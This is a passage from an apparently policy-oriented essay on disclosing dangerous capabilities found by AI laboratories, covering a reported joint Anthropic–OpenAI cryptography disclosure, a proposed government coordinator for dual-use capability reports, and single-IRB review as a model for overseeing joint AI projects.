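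Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had each found cryptographic weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that they urged others to move faster too.

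Bostrom and his co-authors describe this situation, in which at least two groups hold dangerous results at once. Here neither group published, and both discussed disclosure with the same government. That arrangement protects against one company's poor judgement but not against a foreign laboratory that makes the same discovery, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States also do research.

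Secrecy was also incomplete. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said publicly that he had been briefed, could not give all the details, and considered the matter urgent. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, used the wording of the NSA's advice to work out which systems were probably weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects both reactions. Officials could hardly have avoided this, because telling people to replace a system suggests that something is wrong with it.

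Users meanwhile have to trust the companies and the government when they say the danger is not immediate. CIRG had asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Information about failed attacks would help cryptographers choose replacements, and the companies could probably publish some of it without explaining the attacks that worked.

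### A government coordinator for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a permanent channel for such reports. It would work in three steps:

1. A "finder", such as a developer, an outside tester or a university researcher, reports evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
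2. A government coordinator judges how serious the evidence is.
3. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger.

Microsoft's case is a good argument for this channel. With a coordinator, the researchers would have known whom to call before the workshop, and the government could have brought in suppliers they had overlooked. The channel would be even more useful to a university team without Microsoft's contacts.

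The December discoveries are a partial test, since the companies reported them to the government, which then publicly warned defenders. The process pushed large companies to act. But the public does not know when the discoveries were made, so it cannot tell whether the warning was quick.

The test also shows that the NSA has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret. In this case it urged people to abandon the weak systems, but it might be tempted to wait after a future report. The coordinator would be more trustworthy if it belonged to a civilian agency and had to tell an independent body, in confidence, whenever it delayed a warning.

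Deadlines are another difficulty. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws in the United States, generally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not the software's maker has fixed it. That puts pressure on slow companies, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. A coordinator could set a date for reconsidering whether to keep a finding secret, instead of a fixed date for publishing it. The joint statement of 5 December mentions neither kind of date.

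A coordinator would mainly relay information. It could not stop a company from publishing or from continuing dangerous tests unless Congress gave it that power, and it would learn little from laboratories abroad without agreements with other governments. A large collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would also be a tempting target for spies. The leaks before Anthropic's publication suggest that the coordinator should send each defender only the information that defender needs.

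### One lead reviewer for joint projects

Unlike secret findings, joint projects may have too many reviewers examining the same work. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) documented this in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. They submitted one low-risk study to the review boards of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals alone.

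The single-IRB rule is meant to avoid such duplication in federally funded studies of people at several US sites. NIH introduced it for its own grants in January 2018, and the wider federal rule followed in January 2020. The funding agency names the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes. Exceptions include cases where another law, including tribal law, requires local review. An institution that dislikes the decision can still decline to take part.

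The clearest figures on central review predate the rule. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2010) compared cancer research sites that used a central board with sites that relied on their own. Review was about 34 days faster at sites using the central board and took research staff about six fewer hours. But the board cost more to run than it saved, because too few sites used it. The sites using the central board had chosen to join, so a compulsory system might not do as well.

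Research on the rule has focused on how it affects the people who run the boards. For *Reliance Agreements and Single IRB Review of Multisite Research*, Lidz, Pivovarova and colleagues (2018) interviewed board members and staff as the NIH requirement was coming in. Interviewees worried that a distant board would lack local knowledge, and that institutions would need considerable time to agree on who was responsible for what. These negotiations may therefore offset some of the work saved by avoiding duplicate reviews.

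None of these studies measured whether a single board protects people better. GAO found in 2023 that federal agencies had not assessed how well IRBs protect participants under either arrangement. The evidence so far supports the rule as a way to avoid delay and contradictory decisions, but not as a way to catch more dangers.

Relying on a lead reviewer also removes some protection. When every committee has a veto, a dangerous project has to get past all of them, but with a single reviewer, one mistake can be enough to let it through. If the partners can choose the reviewer, they may choose the most lenient one. The federal rule limits this by giving the funding agency the final say, but a privately funded AI project may have no such agency.

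The partners in a joint AI project such as Evo 2 could name the lead reviewer in their contract before training begins, and the other institutions could send the reviewer their concerns in writing. The reviewer would need authority over whoever holds the model's weights, so the contract could require every partner to wait for the reviewer's approval before publishing them and allow appeals to a body that none of the partners controls.
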